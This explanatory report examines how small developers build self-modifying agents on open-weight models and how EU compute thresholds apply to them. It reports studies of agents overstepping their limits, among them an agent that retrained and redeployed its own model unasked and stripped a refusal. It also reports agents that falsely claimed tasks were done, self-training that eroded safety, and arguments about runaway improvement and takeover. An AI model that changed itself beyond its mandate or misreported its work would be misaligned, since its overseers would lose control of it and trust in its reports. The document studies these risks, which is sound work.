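# Oversight of small developers who build self-modifying AI agents on open-weight models

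## How a small developer builds an agent that changes itself

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. A self-modifying agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and changes its own instructions, memory, code or weights as it runs. By late 2026 one person with a good graphics card could download an open-weight model, build an agent around it, and leave the agent to revise itself overnight.

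Legislators and AI companies wrote most AI safety rules for large companies that train a model, test it and then release it. A small developer (an individual, a research group or a firm far below the size and computing thresholds in those rules) starts with a model that someone else has trained, may never release anything, and uses an agent that keeps changing after any testing. Whether a given rule applies to such a developer often depends on which part of the agent changes, who started the change and who else uses the changed agent.

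### What the developer downloads, and what they add

In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source. An open-weight release makes the trained weights public, while an open-source release also includes the training data and code, so that others can study and repeat the training. Most of what people loosely call open AI is only open-weight. Mozilla staff checked sixteen notable releases for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. The developer therefore gets a file of billions of numbers without an account of what went into it.

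DeepSeek releases its models under the MIT licence, and Alibaba releases its Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences let people use, modify and sell the models freely. Other makers attach conditions. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires inference services with revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement, and several licences forbid certain uses. Lambert points out that courts have tested few of these licence terms.

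Every request to a closed model goes through the company's servers, so the company can log it, refuse it or shut the account. An open-weight model runs on the operator's own machine and sends no record of its use, so the download may be the last event that anyone else sees. Users can also strip out the guardrails, because the safety training is in the weights and the operator is free to alter them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) lists this as a drawback alongside the freedom to adapt a model to one's needs.

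A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The scaffold, which many developers call a harness, is the software that makes it an agent. According to Turing Post, one popular open-source package, DeepSeek Harness, supplies tools, memory, an execution loop, a sandbox (a sealed-off space for running code), storage, scheduling and an interface. The loop puts the instructions, some stored memories and the task into the model's input, reads the reply, runs whatever tool the reply names, and feeds the outcome back in until the task is done. The scheduler can start jobs at any hour, including training jobs.

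### The four parts that can change

An agent modifies itself when it rewrites its own file-search tool, but not when it writes a customer's website. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) makes this distinction between the agent and the code it produces. It orders lasting changes to the agent by depth, from memory and skills at the surface to model parameters at the bottom. The four parts below roughly follow that order.

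Instructions are the easiest part of an agent to change. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads the record of a failed task and writes a new rule, such as to check a file path before reading the file. The scaffold adds the rule to a library and puts it into the agent's prompt when a similar task comes up. This takes seconds and involves no training. It also works at hobby scale. *Operational Self-Improvement in a Frozen Qwen3 14B on Consumer Hardware* reports running a 14-billion-parameter model for 19 days on a Mac Mini with 24 GB of memory and no cloud service. The agent added two corrective rules to its own reasoning after checks against a set of 110 test questions. Anyone with access to the machine can read and delete such a rule, but reading it does not show whether the model obeys it. On the same questions, the Mac Mini agent reasoned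 correctly 88 to 100% of the time but never followed the instruction to label its answers.

Memory is what the agent stores about past work and retrieves later. *MindMemOS* (2026) presents a memory layer with an offline phase that its developers call dreaming. In this phase, the software merges duplicate records, resolves conflicts between them and notes where each record came from, using some model calls in idle hours. The records remain readable, but there may soon be thousands of them, more than a two-person firm will read. Deleting one record is easy, but undoing a merge is harder, and without the note of origin it may be impossible to tell which day's work introduced a false record.

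The third part is the scaffold's code. The usual example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025. In both it and its successor, the language model stays fixed while the system rewrites the scaffold around it, keeping an archive of earlier versions to build on (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*). Testing uses the most resources, since every candidate version has to run on real tasks before anyone knows whether it is better. Ordinary software tools can display the resulting changes line by line. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, a paper on agents that screen credit applicants, argues from this that a regulated firm should let only the scaffold, or harness, change. A harness edit has a name, a cause and a test, and the firm can revert it by restoring the old version, but in Akhtyamov's view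 a weight update provides none of these naturally.

That argument has a weakness for a small developer, because the code that records changes is part of the scaffold, and an agent with permission to edit all of its code can edit the record too. However, a downloaded model avoids a problem that Akhtyamov leaves unsolved for hosted models, which is that the provider may replace the model while the harness stays the same. A model file on the firm's own disk changes only if a person or program on that machine alters it.

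The model's weights are the deepest part of the agent. Retraining all of them takes far more memory than running the model, so small developers usually train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen original. The common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one layer of the model multiplies its input by *W*, a table of numbers with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million numbers in all. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and trains two smaller tables, *B* (5,000 by 8) and *A* (8 by 5,000), where 8 is the adapter's rank. The layer then uses *W* + *BA*. Together, *B* and *A* hold 80,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many as *W*.

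How much a night of this costs depends mostly on the size of the model and on how the developer makes the training data:

- Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained a rank-8 adapter each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted from the agent's own day of work. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model in a simulated web shop, a night's training took one to four minutes, and the whole loop fitted on one 24 GB graphics card.
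- Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep-Time Training*, worked with open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. Their method repairs the day's failed attempts, trains on the repaired versions and then applies reinforcement learning. It used 12 to 21 hours of data-centre GPU time per day of experience; at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is roughly $37 to $63 a night.
- Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, did without training. Their 27-billion-parameter agent, which performs household tasks in a text simulation, spent its nights reading its own record and writing direct edits to its weights. The night that produced the one edit it kept took 7.7 hours on the single GPU that also serves the agent.

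An adapter is hard to inspect. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) trains a skill written as a page of text into an adapter, so the agent keeps the behaviour but its prompt no longer contains the readable description. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) compares lessons stored as text with lessons stored in an adapter. Text stays legible and carries over to other model families, while an adapter saves space in the prompt but needs GPU time and works with only one model.

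Fan and colleagues offer a partial counterexample to Akhtyamov's claim that nobody can compare weight updates line by line. Their agent's edit uses three lines of code to add a rank-one term to a single table of weights, so a person can inspect the change and remove it. But the code shows only where the change is and how large it is, not what it does. The agent itself first edited the wrong place, then used the wrong sign, and discovered these mistakes only by running tests.

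Deleting an adapter file restores the original model exactly. In a nightly loop, however, each adapter starts from the previous one. To remove something the agent learned three weeks ago, the developer has to return to the copy from the night before the agent learned it, then repeat or give up all later training. This is possible only if the developer kept that copy. A year of copies fits on an ordinary disk, so failing to keep them is more a matter of habit than of storage cost.

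During training, outsiders sometimes regain some view of the agent. Xia and colleagues send the adapter training to a cloud service, so the user needs no GPU, and start it when the user is asleep, idle at the keyboard or in a meeting. Liu and colleagues use a closed OpenAI model to repair and score the agent's attempts. In both set-ups, another company handles part of the agent's record. The Mac Mini project shows that this isn't technically necessary.

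### Who sets the change going

People use "self-improving" for three quite different situations.

The most ordinary way to change an agent is for the developer to retrain it. The research institute Ai2 (2026) released SERA, a family of open coding models with a training recipe, so that a small business could fine-tune an agent on its own private code. A person, not the agent, chooses the data, starts the training run and decides whether to use the result.

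A developer can also design the agent to retrain itself. The developer writes the training loop, but nobody approves each update. How much the developer leaves to the agent varies widely. Kongsilp fixed the training settings in advance and varied only who chooses the attempts the agent learns from. Cheong and colleagues let an 8-billion-parameter model write the instructions for generating its own training data and choose key training settings, though for one round of improvement at a time. Of the three, Fan and colleagues left the most to their agent, which diagnosed a fault, picked the weights to alter, wrote the edit and decided whether to keep it. They describe the process as free of human intervention. Nobody intervened during the nights, but in designing the process, people capped the agent at 20 rounds of test runs a night and held back a set of practice tasks for a final check.

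In the remaining case, an agent changes itself without being asked. While doing some unrelated job, it edits its own instruction file or adapter folder because this helps with the job or for some reason nobody foresaw. None of the systems above did this. The Mac Mini project calls its rules "autonomous", but they came out of a pipeline its developer had built to produce them. On a small set-up, the scaffold, weights and logs may all sit on one machine under one user account, in which case the agent has the permissions it needs to change itself unless someone removes them.

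A developer who retrains an agent, or builds it to retrain itself, intends it to change, even if not in a particular direction. If an agent changes itself unasked, its developer may not know that anything happened. An agent designed to change can also make changes its developer did not intend. For example, if a firm builds a loop that updates an agent's adapter each night, and the agent one day edits the judge that selects its training examples, the training is still by design but the edit is not.

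### How good the open models are, and what they run on

Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI had published a month before. It scored 337, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on December 1 and was 177 days behind.

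How far open models lag depends on what one measures. *Open-weight models*, a page of analyses by the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months for general ability and six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Semafor reports that the British government's AI institute found a lag of four to seven months for cyber. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Public scores may therefore somewhat overstate the ability of open models.

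Small developers rarely run the leading open-weight models. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it needs over a terabyte of memory and a server with many GPUs. In September 2026, Mozilla compared the best models that run on each level of hardware. The best model for a single server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best for a single GPU scored twenty-three points below. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. If that still holds, a hobbyist can run a model roughly as good as last year's best closed model, which was already a capable agent.

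A mid-sized model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 GB of memory at the usual 16 bits per parameter. Compressed to 4 bits, it takes 16 GB and fits on a 24 GB consumer card. Training an adapter takes more memory, to hold the intermediate results of each training step, but a method called QLoRA trains the adapter on top of the compressed model, so one 80 GB data-centre card should be ample. Some developers also find fine-tuning difficult. In the developer survey that Mozilla published, 79% of respondents used open models, while 27% named computing or infrastructure costs as a challenge and 18% named the difficulty of fine-tuning.

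### The two-person firm

A hypothetical two-person firm downloads a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model under a licence that permits modification. The model's maker trained it on 36 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The firm builds a scaffold around the model to create an agent that does routine office work through email, spreadsheets and small programs.

The founders have designed the agent to retrain itself. Each night the scaffold selects 10 million tokens from the agent's own work and trains an adapter on them, then loads the adapter in the morning. The original weights never change. No person reviews the update, and the firm has no update gate (a test or approval that a change must pass before the changed agent goes into use).

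Ten million tokens is a lot for the firm's agent to generate in a day. Fan and colleagues' household agent generates about 15,000 tokens per task, so the firm's agent would have to complete about 660 tasks of that length. But ten million tokens is little training data, and training on it would probably take an hour or two on one data-centre GPU. After a year of nightly training, the adapter would have seen 3.65 billion tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the number used to train the original model.

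The firm comes in three variants, with the same model and the same nightly loop in each.

- **Private hobby use.** The two founders run the agent at home, for their own non-professional purposes. Nobody else uses it and the altered weights stay on their machine.
- **Paid service.** Customers pay to use the agent over the internet. It trains each night on the work it did for them, so the agent a customer meets on Tuesday is not quite the one from Monday.
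- **Publication of the altered weights.** The founders upload the adapter, or the model with the adapter merged in, to a public hosting site. They can take the page down later, but they cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can start a nightly loop of their own from it.

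## What is known about the risk from self-modifying agents

No agent described so far retrained itself unless a developer had planned for it. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes an experiment in which an agent retrained itself even though no developer had planned for it.

### An agent that retrained its own model unasked

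The experimenters loaded two copies of an open-weight model from the same file. One powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain English into "kelp", a query language the experimenters had invented. It initially scored 0% on test queries, so any later success had to come from something the agent did.

The experimenters told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle such queries correctly. They did not mention training. The agent had access to the application's code, evaluation tools, training software, the model's weights and the means to deploy a new model. It traced the errors to the model it shared with the application, then fine-tuned and redeployed that model. The application and every new instance of the coding agent then ran on the retrained model.

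The repair was reasonable, since engineers often fine-tune a model to teach it a notation it doesn't know. But someone who asks for a bug fix in one application does not expect the agent itself to change. Irregular points out that training and deploying a model are both legitimate engineering work, but together they can produce a lasting change that nobody separately approved.

Whether an agent chose to retrain depended strongly on its capability and its environment. Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when the weights and training tools were accessible, and less often when the experimenters supplied a clear way to fix the problem in the application's own software. The capable models proposed fine-tuning even when the task and code contained no hint of it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

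In the same experiments, a retrained model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the original source. Retraining by an agent also removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that ran on the shared model.

The experiment shows that this behaviour can occur, but it is a poor guide to how often it would occur elsewhere. Irregular's summary gives the direction of each effect but not a rate. The set-up also made retraining unusually attractive, because the model knew nothing of the language and could gain a lot from training, and the agent already had every permission it needed. An agent that occasionally makes a mistake in a spreadsheet has much less reason to retrain a model.

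The permissions, at least, are realistic for a small developer. The two-person firm's nightly loop already requires access to the weights and the training software, and an agent that writes small programs could also write and run a training script. Even if the agent never does this, its work influences the next adapter.

For the firm's paid service, the more pressing problem is probably the information the model memorizes. The agent handles customers' emails and accounts daily, and a model that has memorized one customer's figures may reveal them to another. If the founders later publish the adapter, anything it has memorized will become public too.

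### How harmless training weakens refusals

A model's maker usually trains it to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but later fine-tuning can undo this even when the new data is harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists five studies in which ordinary examples from standard instruction datasets weakened a model's safety training. It also collects several explanations. Safety training seems to act mainly on the first few words of a reply and on a small share of the parameters, so later training can easily disturb it. A model also sees far more text in its original training than in its safety training, and further training may pull it back towards its earlier behaviour.

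Medical models are a useful test because their developers wanted a better doctor's assistant and had no wish to remove refusals. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) scored models on medical safety over three-turn conversations in Japanese, and compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they were built from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 at 8 billion parameters, and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion, the size of the firm's model.

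Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning made the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models less safe but made UltraMedical consistently safer. For MedGemma, the effect depended on the model's size. The result therefore depends heavily on the data and the training method, and a developer cannot predict it from the topic of the training data alone.

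These results carry some measurement uncertainty, because most of the studies use another AI model, called a guard or judge, to decide whether an answer is safe, and fine-tuning can change the style of answers as well as their content. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) examines models that developers have fine-tuned on harmless text in several languages. It compares a guard's verdicts with those of human readers and other judges, and tests whether the guard reacts to the fine-tuned model's answers to harmless questions. A small drop in a safety score may partly be measurement error. A drop of more than a point in two models that share a method and a benchmark is harder to attribute to such error.

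In all of this work a person chose the training data, which is not the case in the firm's nightly loop. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents closer to the firm's. They tested models that generate their own practice tasks and then train on their attempts, including the Absolute-Zero models, which alternate between setting coding problems and solving them. Every model in this group became less safe after training itself. In one experiment, they trained two 7-billion-parameter models this way for 200 steps and measured safety every ten steps. The share of safe answers tended to fall throughout, which suggests that the damage accumulates.

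The same researchers tested SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and trains on a curriculum it builds from its recent failures. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the phishing sites. No attacker had tampered with the training in either case.

These results agree with each other, but they don't transfer directly to the firm. Some of the Absolute-Zero models started from base models, which hadn't had the full safety training that a released assistant receives, so they had less safe behaviour to lose and perhaps lost it more easily. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier. Training on a day of office work is also different from practising code puzzles, and its effects might be milder or worse.

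How much it matters that an agent stops refusing harmful requests also depends on who can reach it. Founders who use the agent privately could remove its refusals on purpose. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. For a private user, losing refusals by accident mostly matters when a stranger's text reaches the agent, such as an email containing instructions to forward the inbox. The paid service is more exposed because customers send it requests all day and its founders may believe that the model maker's safeguards still work.

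### Memory and the limits of undoing a change

An agent can become less likely to refuse harmful requests without any further training. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B, do three rounds of ordinary software repairs and store the strategies it learned, then asked it to write harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the stored strategies and 54.4% with them, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Because the weights had not changed, removing the memory would restore the earlier refusals, but someone would first have to realise that the memory was the cause.

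An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. The researchers wrote 40 short case histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each recording past actions and the feedback they received. They gave seven leading models prompts containing these histories and a new request. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro copied whatever had received good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. One service agent offered refunds that nobody had asked for, and a medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The researchers had written a tempting shortcut into these histories, so the 60% is not an estimate of how agents behave with memories from real work. They reported similar results when they simulated whole conversations instead.

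Tallam (2026) argues in *Layered Mutability* that when a bad memory causes bad behaviour, restoring the agent to an earlier state is harder than it looks, because a change in one part of the agent leaves traces in others. An edited instruction affects what the agent does and therefore what it remembers, and those memories may become training data. Restoring the old instruction doesn't remove the memories or undo the training. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem.

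The paper divides an agent into five layers and gives each a "governance load", a rough score for how hard it is to keep under control. The score depends on four properties, each between 0 and 1: how often the layer changes (*μ*), how strongly it affects the agent's later behaviour (*c*), how easily someone can reverse a change (*r*) and how easily someone can observe one (*o*). The formula is

*g* = *μ* × *c* × (1 − *r*) / (*o* + 0.05)

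where the 0.05 keeps the score finite for a layer that nobody can observe. Tallam chose the values below to illustrate the idea and did not measure them.

| Layer | What it contains | *μ* | *o* | *r* | *c* | Load *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | the base model's general abilities | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | refusals and default behaviour | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
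| Self-narrative | files that describe the agent's role and character | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Memory | stored experience and the rules for retrieving it | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Weights and adapters | changes to the weights during use | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The self-narrative changes more often than any other layer but has the lowest load, because anyone can read it and restore an earlier version. Memory and weights have by far the highest loads. An agent can also rewrite its scaffold's code, but that code has no layer of its own.

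The ranking is sensitive to the guesses behind it. Tallam gives weights and adapters a reversibility of 0.10, but a firm that keeps every night's adapter can return to any of them. With a reversibility of 0.80 instead, the load on the weights drops from 0.90 to 0.20, well below that of memory. But the firm also retrains every night, and if the rate of change rises to memory's 0.70, the load climbs back to 0.70. The formula also assigns zero load to any layer that a developer can restore perfectly, even though nobody can take back the emails the agent sent before the layer was restored. The scheme works best as a checklist of four questions about each part of an agent.

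Tallam also ran a small experiment on the ratchet problem. The agent began with a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that called for short, decisive answers with few caveats, and then had the agent store memories of users who valued speed. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories. At each stage the agent, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, gave advice on five awkward decisions, such as whether to install a security patch when the data was incomplete. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7 for how decisive and sparing with caveats it was.

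The average score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after the edit, then fell to 5.4 after Tallam restored the original description. The share of the shift that remained is therefore (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0), or 0.68.

That number is very weak evidence, because it comes from one model answering five questions, with another model from the same company as the judge. If the judge had scored each of the last five answers one point lower, the share would have been 0.48, and one point higher would have made it 0.88. An agent that gives short answers after training may also just be doing what its users asked. In the training conversations, users said that their team hated long analysis, and one asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. Whether to call this drift depends on whether the developer or the user should decide how the agent behaves, which the experiment doesn't address.

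A follow-up in the same paper used two models from different companies, ten questions, and memories unrelated to the questions. It measured how far each answer's wording and meaning had moved from the original, instead of using a judge. Answers again stayed far from the original after the restoration. On average, 78% of the distance in meaning remained for one model and 80% for the other. But adding fifty unrelated notes to a prompt may change an answer by that much, and Tallam didn't test restoring the description and clearing the memory together. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate the two explanations.

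Neither test changed any weights, but the ratchet problem is still plausible for the firm's chain of nightly adapters, because deleting a bad instruction on Friday does not remove what the agent learned under it from Monday to Thursday. The size of the effect is still unknown.

### Ordinary harms and runaway improvement

The evidence so far concerns ordinary harms, in which an agent becomes less careful, reveals private information or takes unauthorised actions. Agents can do all of this without modifying themselves. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks working with, and sometimes attacking, a group of agents that could run commands on a computer. The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had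 not.

Self-modification can make such failures last longer and spread further. An agent that trains on a conversation in which it obeyed a stranger may become more inclined to obey strangers, whereas a fixed agent would stay the same. Failures can also persist through the tools an agent writes for itself. Shao and colleagues found that agents built on leading models created and reused tools with potential security holes in over 76% of cases. When the agents looked for ready-made tools online, they failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time.

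Runaway improvement is a different kind of risk, in which an agent makes itself better at improving AI, uses the new ability to improve itself again, and continues until its developers can no longer follow or stop it. This can only happen if gains build on each other, whereas ordinary harms can occur without any gain in ability. Most of the agents in Shao and colleagues' study caused trouble by getting worse at something.

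*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest thing to evidence of runaway improvement on a small budget. In the study, an open model with 27 billion parameters had access to its own weights and to its marked answers to maths problems. It could run code, test itself and write new values into the weights, but it could not train. In its best session, the model raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The sessions with the largest gains each took a few hours on a single GPU.

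This weakens the claim that a model needs a large company's computers to improve itself at all. The firm's model is larger than the one that succeeded. Among smaller models in the same family, the one with 2 billion parameters made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion damaged themselves. The 9-billion-parameter model's score fell from 47.5% to zero. The ability to self-improve may therefore become more common as small developers gain access to better models.

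The result is far from runaway improvement. Each session started from the original weights, so the experiment did not test whether one improvement makes the next one easier. In five of the first eight sessions that included an independent check, the model withdrew its edit. The researchers had also pointed the model towards a specific defect, answers that ran on until they hit the length limit. In one example, the unedited model repeated the same sentence 549 times. Fixing this defect makes a model more useful, but this kind of progress is limited, and there may be few defects of that size to find.

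### Whether small developers add much to the risk

Many people who worry about runaway self-improvement do not worry much about small developers, because improving a strong AI system takes many experiments and a lot of computing power. A large laboratory can run thousands of copies of its best agent on these experiments, while a two-person firm can run one copy of a weaker model. They therefore expect that if self-improvement becomes dangerous, it will do so in a large laboratory first, giving everyone else some time to react.

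*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones. It argues that if the closed models are under control and the open ones turn out to be dangerous, the closed models will have six months to warn people and help them prepare, and defenders would still have the stronger systems after that. The essay concludes that the threat of a takeover by open-weight AI is limited.

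Few dispute that the best closed models are ahead of the best open-weight ones, but estimates of the lead vary. Casper and colleagues cite work that puts it at 6 to 12 months, while Raschka's more recent estimate is 93 days. Small developers usually run models that are further behind than the leading open ones. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the danger of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing power and skill.

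How people would use the time is much less clear. A laboratory would have to notice the danger, recognise it as serious and tell others about it, at some cost to its business. Other companies would then have to stop releasing comparable models, or governments in several countries would have to make them stop, all within months. Models that people had already downloaded would remain in use. A model can also become more capable after its release, when someone finds a better way to fine-tune it or builds a better scaffold.

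Those who expect trouble from open models also say that there is no plan for this situation. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that the safeguards closed laboratories rely on offer little protection in open models, because many open models come with few safeguards and users can remove those by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues add that nobody can centrally monitor or recall open-weight models. When OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it returned everyone to the earlier version, but it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b because it has published that model's weights.

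The reassuring argument also assumes that large laboratories keep control of their own systems. *Open Questions On Open Weights* acknowledges that nobody currently knows how to align AI. After a breach involving OpenAI and the model-hosting site Hugging Face, Sabin (2026) reported in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay contained. This makes the laboratories less dependable as a source of warning and defence, but it also supports the view that the largest risk of losing control comes from them.

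There seems to be a strong case that runaway improvement would appear first in a large laboratory, but little reason to expect that the rest of the world would use the delay well. Much of the disagreement is about this second point.

The framework by Tse and colleagues is a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. It covers misuse and accidents, and it lists the unintended loss of safeguards during harmless fine-tuning among the accidents. The organisations left out loss of control on the ground that there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes that risk worse than proprietary release does. They intend to add it if such evidence appears.

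Tse and colleagues only compare open release with closed release, and do not claim that loss of control is unlikely in either. Their position is defensible on the published evidence, since no documented case in the research above involves an open-weight agent that escaped its developer's control and kept improving. However, Z.AI has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the framework acknowledges that developers cannot observe how people use a model after open release. If a small developer's agent escaped control, the company that made the model would probably not hear of it, so a lack of reports is weaker evidence of safety for open models than for closed ones.

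Irregular's experiment is arguably a first piece of the evidence the framework calls for. An agent on a self-hosted system can replace its model's weights, which is impossible for an agent that reaches its model only through a company's servers. But agents inside a large laboratory may also be able to access the weights of the models they run on, and those models are stronger.

The argument about who comes first is weak for ordinary harms. Anybody can already download the models that lost their refusals and absorbed private data, so there is no delay in which to prepare. Computing power also matters less, since a model of any size can leak a customer's accounts. The risk depends mainly on how many people run such agents, what the agents can access, and how many others use or copy them. A hobbyist whose agent reads only the hobbyist's own files can do limited damage. The firm's paid service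 exposes every customer's data to the same nightly update, and a published adapter can spread the effects of a faulty update to people who have never heard of the firm.

Each of these harms is small compared with the harm a runaway system could cause, but there may be many of them. Nobody knows how many because, as Casper and colleagues point out, the spread and use of open-weight models are hard to track.

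## Compute thresholds and the one-third rule for modified models

Lawmakers who want to regulate the most capable AI models need a way to identify them, preferably before release. They most often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or modifying a model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both contain compute thresholds. The European Commission also uses training compute to decide when a downstream modifier, someone who alters another party's general-purpose model, takes on a provider's duties. That test matters most to small developers because they rarely train a model from scratch.

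### How to count training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware: the developer multiplies the number of GPUs by the time they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed in use. The other starts from the model. For a large language model that uses all of its parameters on every token, training compute is roughly

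*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The model uses about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to predict the token. The training software then uses about 2 more per parameter to pass the error back through the layers, and another 2 to calculate how each parameter should change.

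The two-person firm's base model has 32 billion parameters and was trained by its maker on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion, or 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. One night of the firm's own training, on 10 million tokens, takes about 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP. In one example of the hardware method, the Commission assumes that an H100, a common data-centre GPU, runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the firm's night of training takes about 65 minutes on one GPU.

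Some of the Commission's counting rules affect small developers in particular. All operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so compressing the model to 4 bits saves memory but does not lower the count. Repeated passes over the same data count each time. One of the Commission's example models went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as 10 trillion tokens. But developers need not count the extra arithmetic that training software does to save memory, which is common on small graphics cards. The Commission allows estimates to be off by up to 30%.

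The formula slightly overstates the compute needed to train an adapter. The original weights are frozen, so the software skips most of the last step, which calculates how each parameter should change. Training therefore takes about 4 operations per parameter instead of 6, and the firm's night of training uses about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP. The figures below use the full formula, so every threshold looks somewhat closer than it is.

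### What the lines at 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 are for

The lowest threshold separates general-purpose AI models from the rest. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. It based this figure on widely used models with about one billion parameters, most of which took between 10^23 and 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The threshold is only indicative, so a broadly capable model below it may still be general-purpose, while a model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech is not. When the guidelines came out, The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and 126 more that might be. The training compute of the firm's base model is 69 times the threshold.

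The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities matching the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk, which brings heavier duties. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The firm's base model is at an estimated 69% of the threshold and would still be below it, at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, if the true figure were 30% higher.

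The 10^25 threshold has been contentious. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. By April 2026, dozens of models were about to pass the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to changing it, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

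California's SB 53 uses a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model. That is about 14 times the compute used to train the firm's base model. The law's heaviest duties also depend on the developer's revenue.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only when the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used compute "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model".

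The threshold is relative because a fixed one would be stricter for people who modify large models. The same modification takes ten times as much compute on a model with ten times the parameters. If the modifier trains the whole model, the parameter count cancels out, and the modifier crosses the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original maker did. For the firm, that is 12 trillion tokens.

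If the modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of one of its own thresholds. For an original model that poses systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For any other original model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

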